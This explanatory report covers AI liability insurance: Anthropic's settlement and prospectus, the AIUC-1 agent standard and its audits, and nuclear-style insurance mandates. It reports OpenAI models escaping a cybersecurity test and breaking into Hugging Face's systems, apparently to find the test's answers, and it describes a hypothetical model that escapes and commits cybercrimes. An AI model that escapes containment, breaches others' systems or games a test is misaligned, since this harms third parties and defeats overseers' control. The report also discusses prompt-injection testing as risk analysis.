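Anthropic's largest known bill is a $1.5bn settlement with authors over its alleged use of pirated books to train its models. Its lawyers had warned in court of "potentially business-threatening" damages, according to a Financial Times report, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. CSIS describes Anthropic as paying the settlement from its balance sheet, but Semafor said only that some of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds, and Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports only that insurance did not cover the full amount.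 The case is a poor guide to accident insurance because Anthropic allegedly chose to acquire the books, while insurers look for losses that happen at random.

The Financial Times also reported that both companies were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits, and that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. OpenAI said it did not have one. A captive can set money aside for a bad year, but it does very little as private regulation, because no outsider has to be satisfied that the company is safe unless the captive buys reinsurance.

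Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that an American company files before first selling shares to the public, warns that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as quoted by Zeballos-Roig in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, it adds that a catastrophe may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry. Prospectuses list every risk that lawyers can identify, and Nolan counts about 94 pages of them here, so the warning is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely. But it is consistent with what insurers have said about their capacity.

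Anthropic can manage without much insurance, at least for ordinary lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's money on hand at $131bn, 87 times the copyright settlement. In mid-2025 Trout thought a sudden $20bn liability would plausibly bankrupt several start-ups. Anthropic could now pay that in cash, although it has committed roughly $800bn to computing power. In the worked example, the precaution was worth taking once whoever bore the losses had at least $40bn at stake, so a company as rich as Anthropic would have a reason to take it without any insurer's encouragement.

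That leaves the other pressures that Trout identified, especially the race for market share. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that delaying or restricting a model for further safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). An insurer with billions at stake might push for such delays or restrictions, but no insurer is known to have nearly that much at stake in a frontier developer.

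### Does refusing cover change behaviour?

Allen calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States, and says it is currently "regulating by withdrawal". He argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. His main example is the 2012 sanctions on Iranian oil. Most major oil ports turn away tankers without liability insurance, so when the United States and its allies cut off the insurance, Iran's exports plummeted.

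But the tankers stopped because ports demanded proof of insurance. A business can usually start using an AI model without showing anyone its policy, and a company that hasn't noticed an exclusion can't respond to it. Allen's own evidence also suggests that many companies would go ahead uninsured. He reports that large businesses accept contract terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because the alternative is to do without frontier AI. The comparison would be much closer if big customers began demanding proof of AI cover from their suppliers, as they often do for general liability.

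A company that notices the exclusion has more reason to be careful than it had under silent cover, because it now pays for its own AI accidents. A large bank might well test its AI systems more thoroughly. But a firm without the assets to pay damages has much less to lose, and its victims may get nothing.

An exclusion gives a company no guidance on which precautions to take. CG 40 47 removes the same cover however thoroughly a company tests its AI, and the company can't regain it by improving. When cyber insurers required multi-factor authentication, clients at least knew what to do. An exclusion may even discourage companies from keeping detailed records of their AI use, because those records could help the insurer refuse a claim.

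An insurer with many clients has a reason to pay for safety measures that benefit all of them. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gives the example of an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood, which gains more from a fire-resistant house than the homeowner does because the neighbours' houses are safer too. If insurers exclude AI, nobody has the same reason to pay for research that would make every client's systems safer.

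Insurers' refusal also puts most of the pressure on deployers, who can do little to fix the underlying model. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A firm that pays $50,000 a year and loses $5m because of a faulty model could recover at most $50,000. The big developers promise to cover their customers against intellectual property claims, and Sellers reports that Anthropic has given some uncapped indemnities. But deployers generally have no such promise for losses such as injury, discrimination or fraud, and an exclusion may leave them without insurance as well.

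A contract with a customer doesn't protect a developer from claims by third parties. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI covering the matter. It asked for a full log of what the models had done and $100m worth of computing for defence, and OpenAI had not agreed by the time Allen wrote. Liability could matter a great deal in a case like this, but exclusions in other companies' insurance policies do nothing to make OpenAI contain its models better.

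More hopefully, exclusions may create customers for insurers that inspect their clients. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and underwriters at Beazley now ask clients how they govern their AI before covering them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) makes its cover for AI agents conditional on an audit. These policies give deployers a way to qualify for cover. But specialist policies pay at most $25m to $50m per client, which may matter to a small software company but hardly matters to a frontier developer.

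### Is missing information the main problem?

Allen starts from the nine criteria for insurability that the actuary Baruch Berliner devised in 1982. The Geneva Association judged that generative AI fails three of them outright, but Allen's paper gives two different lists of the three. Both include maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, while the third item is loss frequency in one and average loss in the other. Allen considers information asymmetry the most fundamental, because an insurer that can't see how its clients use AI can't guard against moral hazard and adverse selection. Economists have argued since the 1970s that markets with this problem shrink or disappear.

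Some evidence supports this diagnosis. Insurers have been more willing to cover AI that they can examine. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. AXA XL's 2024 cover is for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models and excludes those that only use a service such as ChatGPT.

Missing information does less to explain the low limits. Insurers could afford to inspect a frontier developer closely, so the obstacle to covering one is the size of the possible loss. If insurers found out exactly which models their clients used, they would mostly discover that everyone used the same few. That would help them limit their exposure to each model, but they still couldn't spread the risk.

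The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insurability would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop as it did for cyber. Allen answers that his four proposals would bring that market years closer.

The cheapest proposal is a national database of AI incidents at NIST, the American standards agency. Part of it would be voluntary and anonymous, like the system pilots have used to report near misses since 1976. Companies in healthcare and critical infrastructure would have to report severe incidents. Allen says the voluntary part needs no new law, but pilots report partly because it gives them limited protection from enforcement. Companies using AI mainly fear private lawsuits, and Allen himself looks to legislation to keep their reports out of court. The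 database would also leave out systems that ran without trouble, the same gap that limited Verizon's cyber study.

Allen also wants state regulators, with federal help, to agree how broad AI exclusions should be, map the gaps they leave, and make insurers declare whether each kind of policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar disclosure rule for cyber from 2019. Requiring disclosure looks like the most useful proposal in the short run, because clients would find out about gaps before an accident. Narrower exclusions are less clearly useful, because if regulators forced insurers to cover AI that they still couldn't assess, clients would again pay a flat premium.

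For disasters too large for insurers, the government would cover losses beyond two layers of private money. The July report suggests about $500m of private cover, followed by an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions, an arrangement borrowed from nuclear insurance. Allen argues that if the optimists are right, the government's layer will never pay out and so will cost nothing. But Abraham and Sharkey are optimistic that a market will grow, which doesn't rule out a catastrophe. A free guarantee also creates moral hazard before anyone claims on it.

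Allen's last proposal is for governments to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess AI systems, and to speed up the writing of standards for them to apply. This proposal follows most directly from his diagnosis. It is also the one in which his sponsor has a stake, since the non-profit Fathom developed the idea and funded the paper. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would shop around for a lenient verifier, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that verifiers would need a public licence, and that the state bills would stop their staff from owning shares in the companies they assess. The ban on owning shares would remove one conflict of interest, but a strict verifier could still lose paying clients.

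An AI verifier starting work now would also have to choose what to check with very little evidence about which criteria prevent losses, and insurers that exclude AI won't be collecting that evidence. Fire insurers had far more to learn from when they founded the National Fire Protection Association, which writes America's fire codes, in 1896, because they had already been paying for fires for well over a century. The example is Allen's own, but it points against his claim that in earlier industries "the standard comes first, and the market forms around it".

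## AIUC-1: a standard, an audit and an insurance policy sold together

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to build a standard for AI agents and an insurance market for them at the same time. It publishes a set of requirements called AIUC-1, tests agents against them, and arranges insurance for vendors (companies that sell agents to other businesses) whose agents pass.

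AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15m from investors who included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, had been Anthropic's first product hire. Another founder, Rajiv Dattani, had led insurance work at McKinsey and run operations at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. By September 2026 the company had raised $40m, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026).

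Kvist expects vendors whose agents pass the audit to get better insurance terms and better access to customers. He likens AIUC-1 to SOC 2, a security audit that start-ups use to win the trust of large customers. A vendor might therefore want a certificate even if it saves little on insurance. Kvist predicted a $500bn market for agent insurance by 2030, more than 50 times what American cyber insurers collected in 2025. But *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) described start-up founders' first reactions as mixed.

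### What the standard requires

The 15 July 2026 release of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six domains. AIUC attached the full text to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
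| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to hijack the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent offensive content and high-risk advice |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent made-up answers and unauthorised actions |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each major change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |

Under each requirement, AIUC lists things a company "should" do and things it "may" do. Some whole requirements are optional, including those to send high-risk outputs to a human reviewer and to let users pause or stop the agent. A certified agent may lack both safeguards, and a buyer would probably not guess this from the certificate.

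AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The early 2026 revision merged two requirements into others and added controls for voice agents. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* attributes the new controls to the spread of such agents. (Mindgard sells security testing for AI, so it gains if more companies seek certificates.) Quarterly revision is faster than cyber insurers' yearly changes, but a buyer comparing two certificates has to check which version each vendor passed.

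### One requirement, from text to evidence

Requirement D003 covers "tool calls", the commands an agent sends to other software. Companies must stop an agent from using tools to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond its remit. AIUC gave the FSB the example of an agent that attempts a refund it has no authority to make.

Suppose the agent handles complaints for an online shop. The vendor first shows the auditor the configuration that lists which tools the agent can use and checks each command before it runs. The vendor then shows the settings that limit the number or size of refunds the agent can issue, followed by the logs of the commands it has sent. The vendor can also require a human to approve sensitive actions, but AIUC treats this as a supplement.

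All of this shows that controls exist. Requirement D004 calls for outside experts to check whether they work by testing the agent's tool calls at least every three months. The testers try to make the agent issue improper refunds, open restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. The final report records the pass criteria, any failures, and whether the vendor's fixes passed a retest. Such testing can catch gaps that cyber insurers' yes-or-no questions missed.

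However, the standard does not set the size of the refund limit. A shop could let its agent refund up to $50 at a time or up to $5,000, and either limit would comply. If the agent wrongly issued 100 refunds in a day, the shop could lose up to $5,000 under the lower limit and up to $500,000 under the higher one. AIUC leaves the limit to the business using the agent, which is reasonable, since businesses differ in how much risk they can bear. But an insurer can't price the policy from the certificate alone, because it also needs to know the limit.

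### Who audits and who tests

AIUC and the vendor between them control most of the process.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the standard | AIUC, with advice from companies such as Cisco and Microsoft |
| Accredit auditors | AIUC |
| Choose the auditor | The vendor |
| Examine the vendor's controls | The accredited auditor |
| Attack the agent in tests | AIUC |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
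| Design and price the insurance | AIUC |
| Pay claims | A licensed insurer |

Schellman, an established security auditing firm, became the first accredited auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026). A certificate lasts 12 months, provided the agent keeps passing quarterly tests. Mindgard points out that AIUC has published no procedure for when an agent fails one. A buyer therefore can't tell whether the vendor would lose its certificate at once or get time to fix the problem.

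The tests simulate more than 5,000 attacks and awkward situations, modelled on failures of real AI systems. Many involve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email or web page. One kind of attack can appear in many versions, so there are fewer kinds of attack than tests. Mindgard therefore advises buyers to ask whether the tests suit their particular agent, since an agent that writes code can do damage that one answering the telephone can't.

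AIUC prefers to judge agents by records of what they did. Some models display their reasoning before they act, and the FSB had suggested that banks keep a record of it. AIUC replied that this reasoning may not match the steps the model took, so it can give false assurance. Logs of commands, permissions and human approvals are easier to verify.

### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company with a policy based on AIUC-1, and announced its cover on 11 February (ElevenLabs, 2026). Its platform runs more than three million voice agents, which other businesses use for work such as customer support and sales. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the policy covers what those agents do for ElevenLabs' customers. For example, if an agent gives a caller false information, the policy may pay for the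 resulting loss.

The agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs says the results confirm that the agents are robust and that the tests give insurers the risk profile they need. It did not publish how many tests the agents failed.

Even if the agents had passed all 5,835 tests, they could still be failing about one time in 2,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence), assuming each test were an independent sample of the difficult situations they meet. If each of the three million agents met one such situation a day, that would mean about 1,500 failures a day. The real rate could be lower, because testers choose unusually hard cases, or higher, because testing thousands of variations on a few attacks reveals little about how the agents would handle a new one.

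An insurer's expected loss depends on how often agents meet dangerous situations, how often they then fail, and what each failure costs. Testing helps insurers estimate the failure rate, but for the other two they need records of agents in use and of the resulting claims. The ElevenLabs policy is less than a year old, and no claim on an AIUC policy has become public.

ElevenLabs did not name its insurer, its premium or its limit either. AIUC's policies in general cover losses of up to $50m, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. That is a lot for one agent's mistake, but all of ElevenLabs' agents share a platform, so one faulty update could affect them together. Divided among three million agents, $50m is about $17 each. The limit also looks small beside AIUC's own sales pitch, which Neely summarises as the danger that a $20 coding agent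 could cause $200m of damage.

Mindgard, relying on media reports, describes AIUC as a managing general agent, a firm that designs, prices and sells policies on behalf of licensed insurers, which pay the claims. Beazley is the only such insurer Mindgard names. AIUC earns commission on the premiums and perhaps a further payment when claims are low.

AIUC has published no prices, so it is unclear how much a vendor can save by being safer. The company told Reinsurance News that both the cost and the availability of cover depend on audit results, as in the last row of the worked example. But a vendor either passes or fails certification. If the premium depended only on that result, a vendor that had passed would gain no more from further precautions than the firm with a flat premium did.

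More vendors have since sought certificates. Fieldguide (2026), whose agents help accounting firms with audits, announced one in May after an audit by Schellman. An ElevenLabs customer took four weeks to obtain another for an agent that answers property enquiries. ElevenLabs says its engineers helped make that agent safer during certification. This claim is the closest thing to evidence that AIUC-1 has changed how a product behaves, but ElevenLabs was advertising the certificate when it made the claim.

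### Insuring an AI system's performance

Munich Re, the German reinsurer, has insured AI differently since 2018. A vendor promises its customers a level of performance that they can measure, Munich Re's own staff assess the system, and the policy pays if the system falls short. Suppose a vendor promises that its software will catch 95% of fraudulent payments, but it catches only 90%. A customer facing $10m of attempted fraud loses $1m instead of $500,000, and the policy covers the extra $500,000.

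Munich Re's approach avoids some of the difficulties with AIUC-1. Munich Re relies on its own assessment when it insures a product, so it stands to lose money if it tests carelessly. Both sides can settle a claim by checking the results against the promised 95%, and the vendor knows what it has to improve.

Performance cover requires someone to define and count the failures. That's fairly easy for a fraud detector, which repeats one task. An agent that reads email, searches files and spends money can go wrong in ways that no single error rate captures, and the worst of them may be rare. AIUC-1 is better suited to such agents because it examines what they are able to do. Performance cover also mainly protects a vendor's own customers, and under Trout's framework this is where insurers add the least.

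Armilla, a Canadian start-up, falls between AIUC and Munich Re. It assesses AI systems and arranges insurance for them. Like AIUC, it depends on other people's capital, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London have carried the risk since 2025. Its conditions for paying out are closer to Munich Re's, because its policy can pay out when a system performs worse than it did at the initial assessment.

### Do the historical precedents fit?

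In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist present AIUC as the latest in a line of insurers that made new technology safe. They start with the Philadelphia Contributionship, which Benjamin Franklin helped found in 1752. They call it America's first fire insurance mutual, an insurer owned by the people it insures.

Property owners in Charleston, South Carolina, had formed an earlier fire mutual in the 1730s, but a great fire ruined it in 1740. It may be the more useful precedent for AI, because its members' houses stood close together and burned on the same day. An insurer whose clients all depend on the same few models could likewise face many claims at once.

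The Contributionship regulated its members. It sent surveyors to inspect houses before insuring them, and in 1781 it decided to refuse houses with trees in front because the trees got in firefighters' way. In 1784, some of the owners responded by founding a rival that would insure such houses for a higher premium. Competition weakened the rule, as critics of regulation by insurance would predict, but owners still paid for the extra danger.

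The Contributionship's effect on the city is harder to judge. Philadelphians had been building in brick since the seventeenth century, and Franklin had organised a volunteer fire company in 1736, 16 years before the insurer existed. Trout and colleagues are right that the insurer encouraged precautions, but they give it more credit than can easily be demonstrated.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) resembles AIUC more closely. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, began testing equipment in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers worried about electric wiring. UL went on to write standards and certify products, and manufacturers eventually paid for the tests. This helps AIUC's case because it shows that a tester can take money from the companies it tests and still earn lasting trust.

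But neither UL nor the Contributionship had AIUC's combination of incentives. AIUC has outside investors who expect it to grow, and it earns money both as its standard spreads and from the insurance policies that follow. UL did not sell insurance, and it was a non-profit for most of its history. The Contributionship sold insurance, but it was owned by the householders who would bear the losses.

### The conflict of interest

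The security researcher Zack Korman argues that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step, because it writes the framework, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has followed such certificates for years, calls this the most consequential question about the scheme in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, and compares it to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. Vendors can also choose their own auditors, which adds to the problem because auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be quick and lenient. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises the same concern about frontier developers.

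AIUC's founders answer that, unlike the rating agencies, they lose money if certified agents cause losses. Mindgard notes that AIUC's exposure is through its commission, so the answer is less convincing than it would be from an insurer that paid its own claims. AIUC could lose far less than the insurer. Suppose a vendor pays $1m for $50m of cover and AIUC takes 20% of the premium. If the agent then causes a $50m loss, the insurer pays $50m, while AIUC keeps its $200,000 and loses any bonus for low claims. The real terms are not public, but any ordinary commission would leave a similar gap.

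AIUC would probably suffer in other ways. An insurer that had just paid $50m might stop working with it, and few buyers would trust its next certificate. That could put a start-up with one main product out of business. But this threat works best against blatant failures, because a slightly lenient test might go unnoticed for years, especially while claims are rare. The insurer has much more money at stake and can refuse to back a policy, so the rigour of AIUC-1 may depend on how closely Beazley and any other partners check AIUC's work.

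AIUC disclosed to the FSB that it gains commercially when companies adopt outside assurance, and said it had therefore kept its recommendations neutral between vendors. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers could become "a source of correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC-1 too. If its tests miss a weakness, every certified agent may have it, and the insurer will have written policies on all of them.

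### Does a certificate reward paperwork?

Zeltser warns that a vendor can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone. Mindgard is more favourable, and stresses that the security, safety and reliability domains all involve attacks on the live agent. The standard supports both points. Six of its 51 requirements call for regular testing by outsiders, covering hostile attacks, harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's scope, risks specific to the customer, made-up answers and tool calls. These are some of the most likely ways for an agent to cause a loss.

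Elsewhere the standard can be undemanding. One requirement is to protect trade secrets, but the only measure companies "should" take is to advise users to keep confidential information out of the system. They "may" also use software that detects such information in the agent's answers. On copyright, the main item is a record of whatever protection the model's developer offers. The accountability domain, the largest of the six, consists mostly of policies, plans, logs and reviews. A plan that names who can shut the agent down might well limit the damage from an accident, but it does little to prevent one.

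A certificate can also cover less than the buyer assumes. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to certify, with which tools and which data. Two agents sold under the same brand could have different tools and data. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which version the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

AIUC similarly told the FSB that a supplier's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has set up the product safely, and that the bank should test the system as it will use it. ElevenLabs advertises that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to their own certificate. On AIUC's reasoning, the rest matters a great deal, because it includes what each customer connects the agent to and what they allow it to do.

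Agents also change after they pass. AIUC advises banks to reassess an agent when its model, instructions, tools or permissions change. Under AIUC-1, the vendor must test and approve major changes itself, but AIUC tests the agent only once a quarter. A vendor that switched to a new model the day after a test could run it for nearly three months before AIUC tested it.

### How far AIUC-1 reaches into frontier development

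Kvist's ambitions go beyond customer service. In *What Will You Build For*, an interview on the blog of the Cosmos Institute, one of AIUC's backers, he described his work as underwriting frontier AI systems. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that good models of the risks such systems pose are a critical missing part, and say that AIUC is among the organisations working on them.

The standard requires very little of frontier developers. Its two society requirements cover help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, the main evidence is the model developer's own test results. A vendor can gather these without doing any testing, and the developer does not have to do anything new. Vendors must also vet their model suppliers, but on matters such as privacy, security and legal compliance.

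None of AIUC-1's 51 requirements deals with how a developer contains a model during training or internal testing. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 escaped from a test that OpenAI was running, so a certificate held by one of OpenAI's customers would have made no difference. AIUC's maximum cover of $50m is also too small to matter much to a frontier developer.

AIUC argues in its defence that testing a model on its own can't show whether a particular product is safe, because so much depends on the product's tools and permissions. That's true, as the refund example illustrates. AIUC told the FSB that model-level and product-level testing complement each other. It also called for model providers to disclose information more consistently and for customers to pool their assessments of those providers.

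AIUC-1 could still influence frontier developers indirectly. If vendors found that agents built on one developer's model failed fewer tests, they would have a reason to switch to that model, and other developers would have a reason to improve theirs. This should work reasonably well for weaknesses such as prompt injection, which harm vendors and their customers. It would do much less about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a vendor selling a customer-service agent loses nothing when the attacker uses a different product.

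## Nuclear insurance and the proposal to make frontier developers insure against catastrophe

A standard for companies that sell AI agents, such as AIUC-1, does little to stop frontier models from harming third parties. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with a similar problem by requiring nuclear reactor owners to buy insurance that covers harm to their neighbours. Several proposals would make frontier developers buy similar insurance, and most borrow from the Act.

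### How American nuclear insurance works

In the early years of commercial nuclear power, utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers did not offer. Congress required reactor owners to insure and, in return, limited how much they could owe the public. Owners also accept all the liability for a nuclear accident, and after a severe release of radiation they give up most of their legal defences, so a neighbour who falls ill doesn't have to prove that the owner was careless.

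The cover has two layers, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Owners buy $500m of private insurance for each site from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies and the only seller. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1m. If an accident costs the public more than $500m, owners across the country share the excess equally, up to about $158m per reactor. Owners pay into this second layer only after an accident, and with 95 reactors in the scheme it can raise about $15bn.

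A 5% surcharge can bring the total to about $16.3bn, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether victims get more. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, has cost the Japanese public more than $90bn. The limit for a similar accident at one American site would be $47.8bn. Victims might also have to wait, because owners need not pay more than $24.7m per reactor each year. At that rate, collecting the second layer would take over six years.

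Critics call the cap a subsidy because it leaves the public to bear losses above it. If the reactor industry had a 1% yearly chance of a $100bn accident, the expected loss would be $1bn a year, of which the industry would bear about $163m and the public the other $837m. Supporters answer that the money is certain to be available, whereas victims who sued in the ordinary way might wait longer or find that the owner could not pay.

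So far, accidents have cost insurers far less than the cap, and none has reached the second layer. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the pool had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. It eventually paid about $71m in claims and legal costs.

The second layer gives owners a strong reason to care about safety at one another's plants and a weaker reason to spend money on safety at their own. A company with one reactor would owe the same $158m whether the accident happened at its own plant or another company's. The layer encourages safety only if owners can find out what the others are doing and press them to improve.

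### What the industry's inspectors added

ANI employs nuclear engineers, who inspect plants and send recommendations to the owners. ANI uses their findings to set an "engineering rating factor", which can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that this factor correlates with the NRC's assessments and with the industry's own safety index, so the engineers can apparently tell better plants from worse ones, which cyber insurers often couldn't do with their clients because they relied on questionnaires. But the correlation doesn't show that a surcharge has ever made a plant safer, and a surcharge on a premium of about $1m is small compared with the cost of running a reactor.

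ANI was already insuring American reactors when Three Mile Island melted down. Trout concedes that this supports the sceptics' case, though nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without ANI.

After the accident, the owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They also founded a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). INPO gives each operator a report card, collects good practices and borrows engineers from member companies. It influences owners mostly through peer pressure, but also through their insurance. The NRC requires at least $1.06bn of cover at each site to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. NEIL is currently the only company that provides this cover, and it insures only INPO members, so an owner that left INPO would struggle to meet the government's requirement.

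INPO has used its influence at least once to remove a company's leaders. After a utility ignored its warnings, INPO shared them with the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, citing Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*). INPO's power here depended partly on the NRC's ability to revoke the utility's licence.

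Scholars who have studied INPO generally think it works well. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) also lists it among the contributors to the industry's good safety record. In 2025, 90 of 95 reactors reached the NRC's top performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to this record, because Three Mile Island also led to much stricter government regulation. INPO probably helped, but its effect can't be measured separately without a comparable American industry that had the regulation and no INPO.

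The industry's fear for its shared reputation has also led it to keep information from the public. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence began to emerge about how the owner ran the plant and how the manufacturer checked its work. The two companies abruptly settled, and Trout says other plant owners had pressed them to do so.

NEIL is also an imperfect model for an AI insurer because it insures its members' own property. A meltdown destroys an expensive reactor, so the owner wants to prevent it even if the neighbours would be unharmed. A developer whose model helps someone sabotage a power grid may lose no property of its own. Insurance against that kind of damage would be more like ANI's cover for harm to the public, and ANI's record is less impressive than NEIL's.

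### Limited, strict and exclusive liability

In 2024, Trout proposed adapting the nuclear rules to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or whether they involved critical infrastructure or weapons of mass destruction. The developer's liability for these events would be strict, exclusive and limited.

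Strict liability would be a big change from current law. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?*, developers are now generally liable only if they left out a well-established precaution, and the victim must prove that it would have prevented the harm. This is hard to do in a field with few established precautions. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to identify a missing precaution, and insurers would gain less from coaching clients to avoid blame.

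Under exclusive liability, victims could claim only from the developer. Insurers could then put all the money they are willing to risk behind one policy, instead of also insuring the cloud provider and the deployer against the same accident. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent these accidents most cheaply, especially as models become more autonomous. But deployers would have less reason to be careful about, say, connecting a model to a power station. This is a serious drawback while deployers still decide what an agent can do, as the refund limits in AIUC-1 showed.

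The liability cap is the hardest part to justify. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a cap well above developers' assets would make little difference to what they could pay. Without a cap, premiums could be prohibitive. Trout also doubts that a cap much above $200bn would make developers more careful. For the richest companies, that figure conflicts with the bankruptcy argument. Alphabet has net assets in the hundreds of billions, so a $200bn cap might reduce what it stood to lose. The bankruptcy argument works better for start-ups, although Anthropic's cash holdings show how quickly a start-up's assets can exceed a figure written into law.

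### Why rich developers might take too little care

In December 2025, Trout argued that other distortions matter at least as much as judgment-proofness, so even a developer with enough money to pay damages might need an insurer to make it careful. By then Trout was working for AIUC, which could benefit if governments made AI insurance compulsory, though the 2024 papers had already called for a mandate.

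Competition for market share leads developers to spend heavily on safety work that attracts customers, such as stopping a chatbot from inventing facts, and to neglect preventing rare disasters, which wins few customers and may delay a release. As evidence of this neglect, Trout cites reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey is weaker evidence than the reports, since researchers in many fields might want more research, but together they make it plausible that competition leads developers to give catastrophic risk a lower priority.

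Rivals can also copy a developer's safety research, so an insurer covering all the developers has more reason to pay for such research than any one developer does. Trout accepts that such an insurer would not fund speculative new ways of building AI that are irrelevant to its clients' existing products.

Developers also share a reputation. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had nothing to do with the accident. A careless AI developer could similarly damage the whole industry while bearing only part of the loss.

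Even well-meaning developers can create risk by acting separately, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one releases it. A mutual could reduce this risk by letting members see and object to one another's plans.

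Overconfidence makes the problem worse. The founder who builds the most powerful system fastest may be the one who most underestimates the danger, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Insurers have learned to charge more when they are unsure. A premium also turns the risk of an unlikely future disaster into a bill the developer must pay this year.

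Some developers may expect the government to bail them out after a disaster. Trout thinks this expectation is growing as politicians come to see AI as essential to the economy and national security, but adds that it partly conflicts with the argument about reputation. A government that responds to a disaster by restricting the industry is less likely to bail it out.

### Two kinds of compulsory insurance

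Trout argues that a badly designed mandate would do almost nothing about these distortions, and compares two designs.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier |
| Which harms | Many kinds, including small accidents | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100m | About $2bn or more |
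| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers must cover them |
| Captives | Allowed | Pure captives barred |
| Likely insurer | Several competing companies | One mutual or compulsory pool |

Under the broad mandate, insurers would compete for a new market and might set low prices to attract clients and collect data. With at most $100m at stake on each policy, an insurer could wait for claims before working out what causes them. It would also have less time to assess each of its thousands of clients. The biggest developers would insure themselves through captives and so avoid outside scrutiny.

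The narrow mandate would force someone to study catastrophic risks before the first catastrophe. As an example of the accidents it is meant to address, Trout describes a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did something similar on a smaller scale.

Insurers are not ready to sell such cover. They told Trout that a few insurers might offer policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of about 6–10% of the limit. Nuclear site owners pay about 0.2% of the limit a year. Trout expects the market to fail somewhere above $500m, so a $2bn mandate with no other help might halt frontier development.

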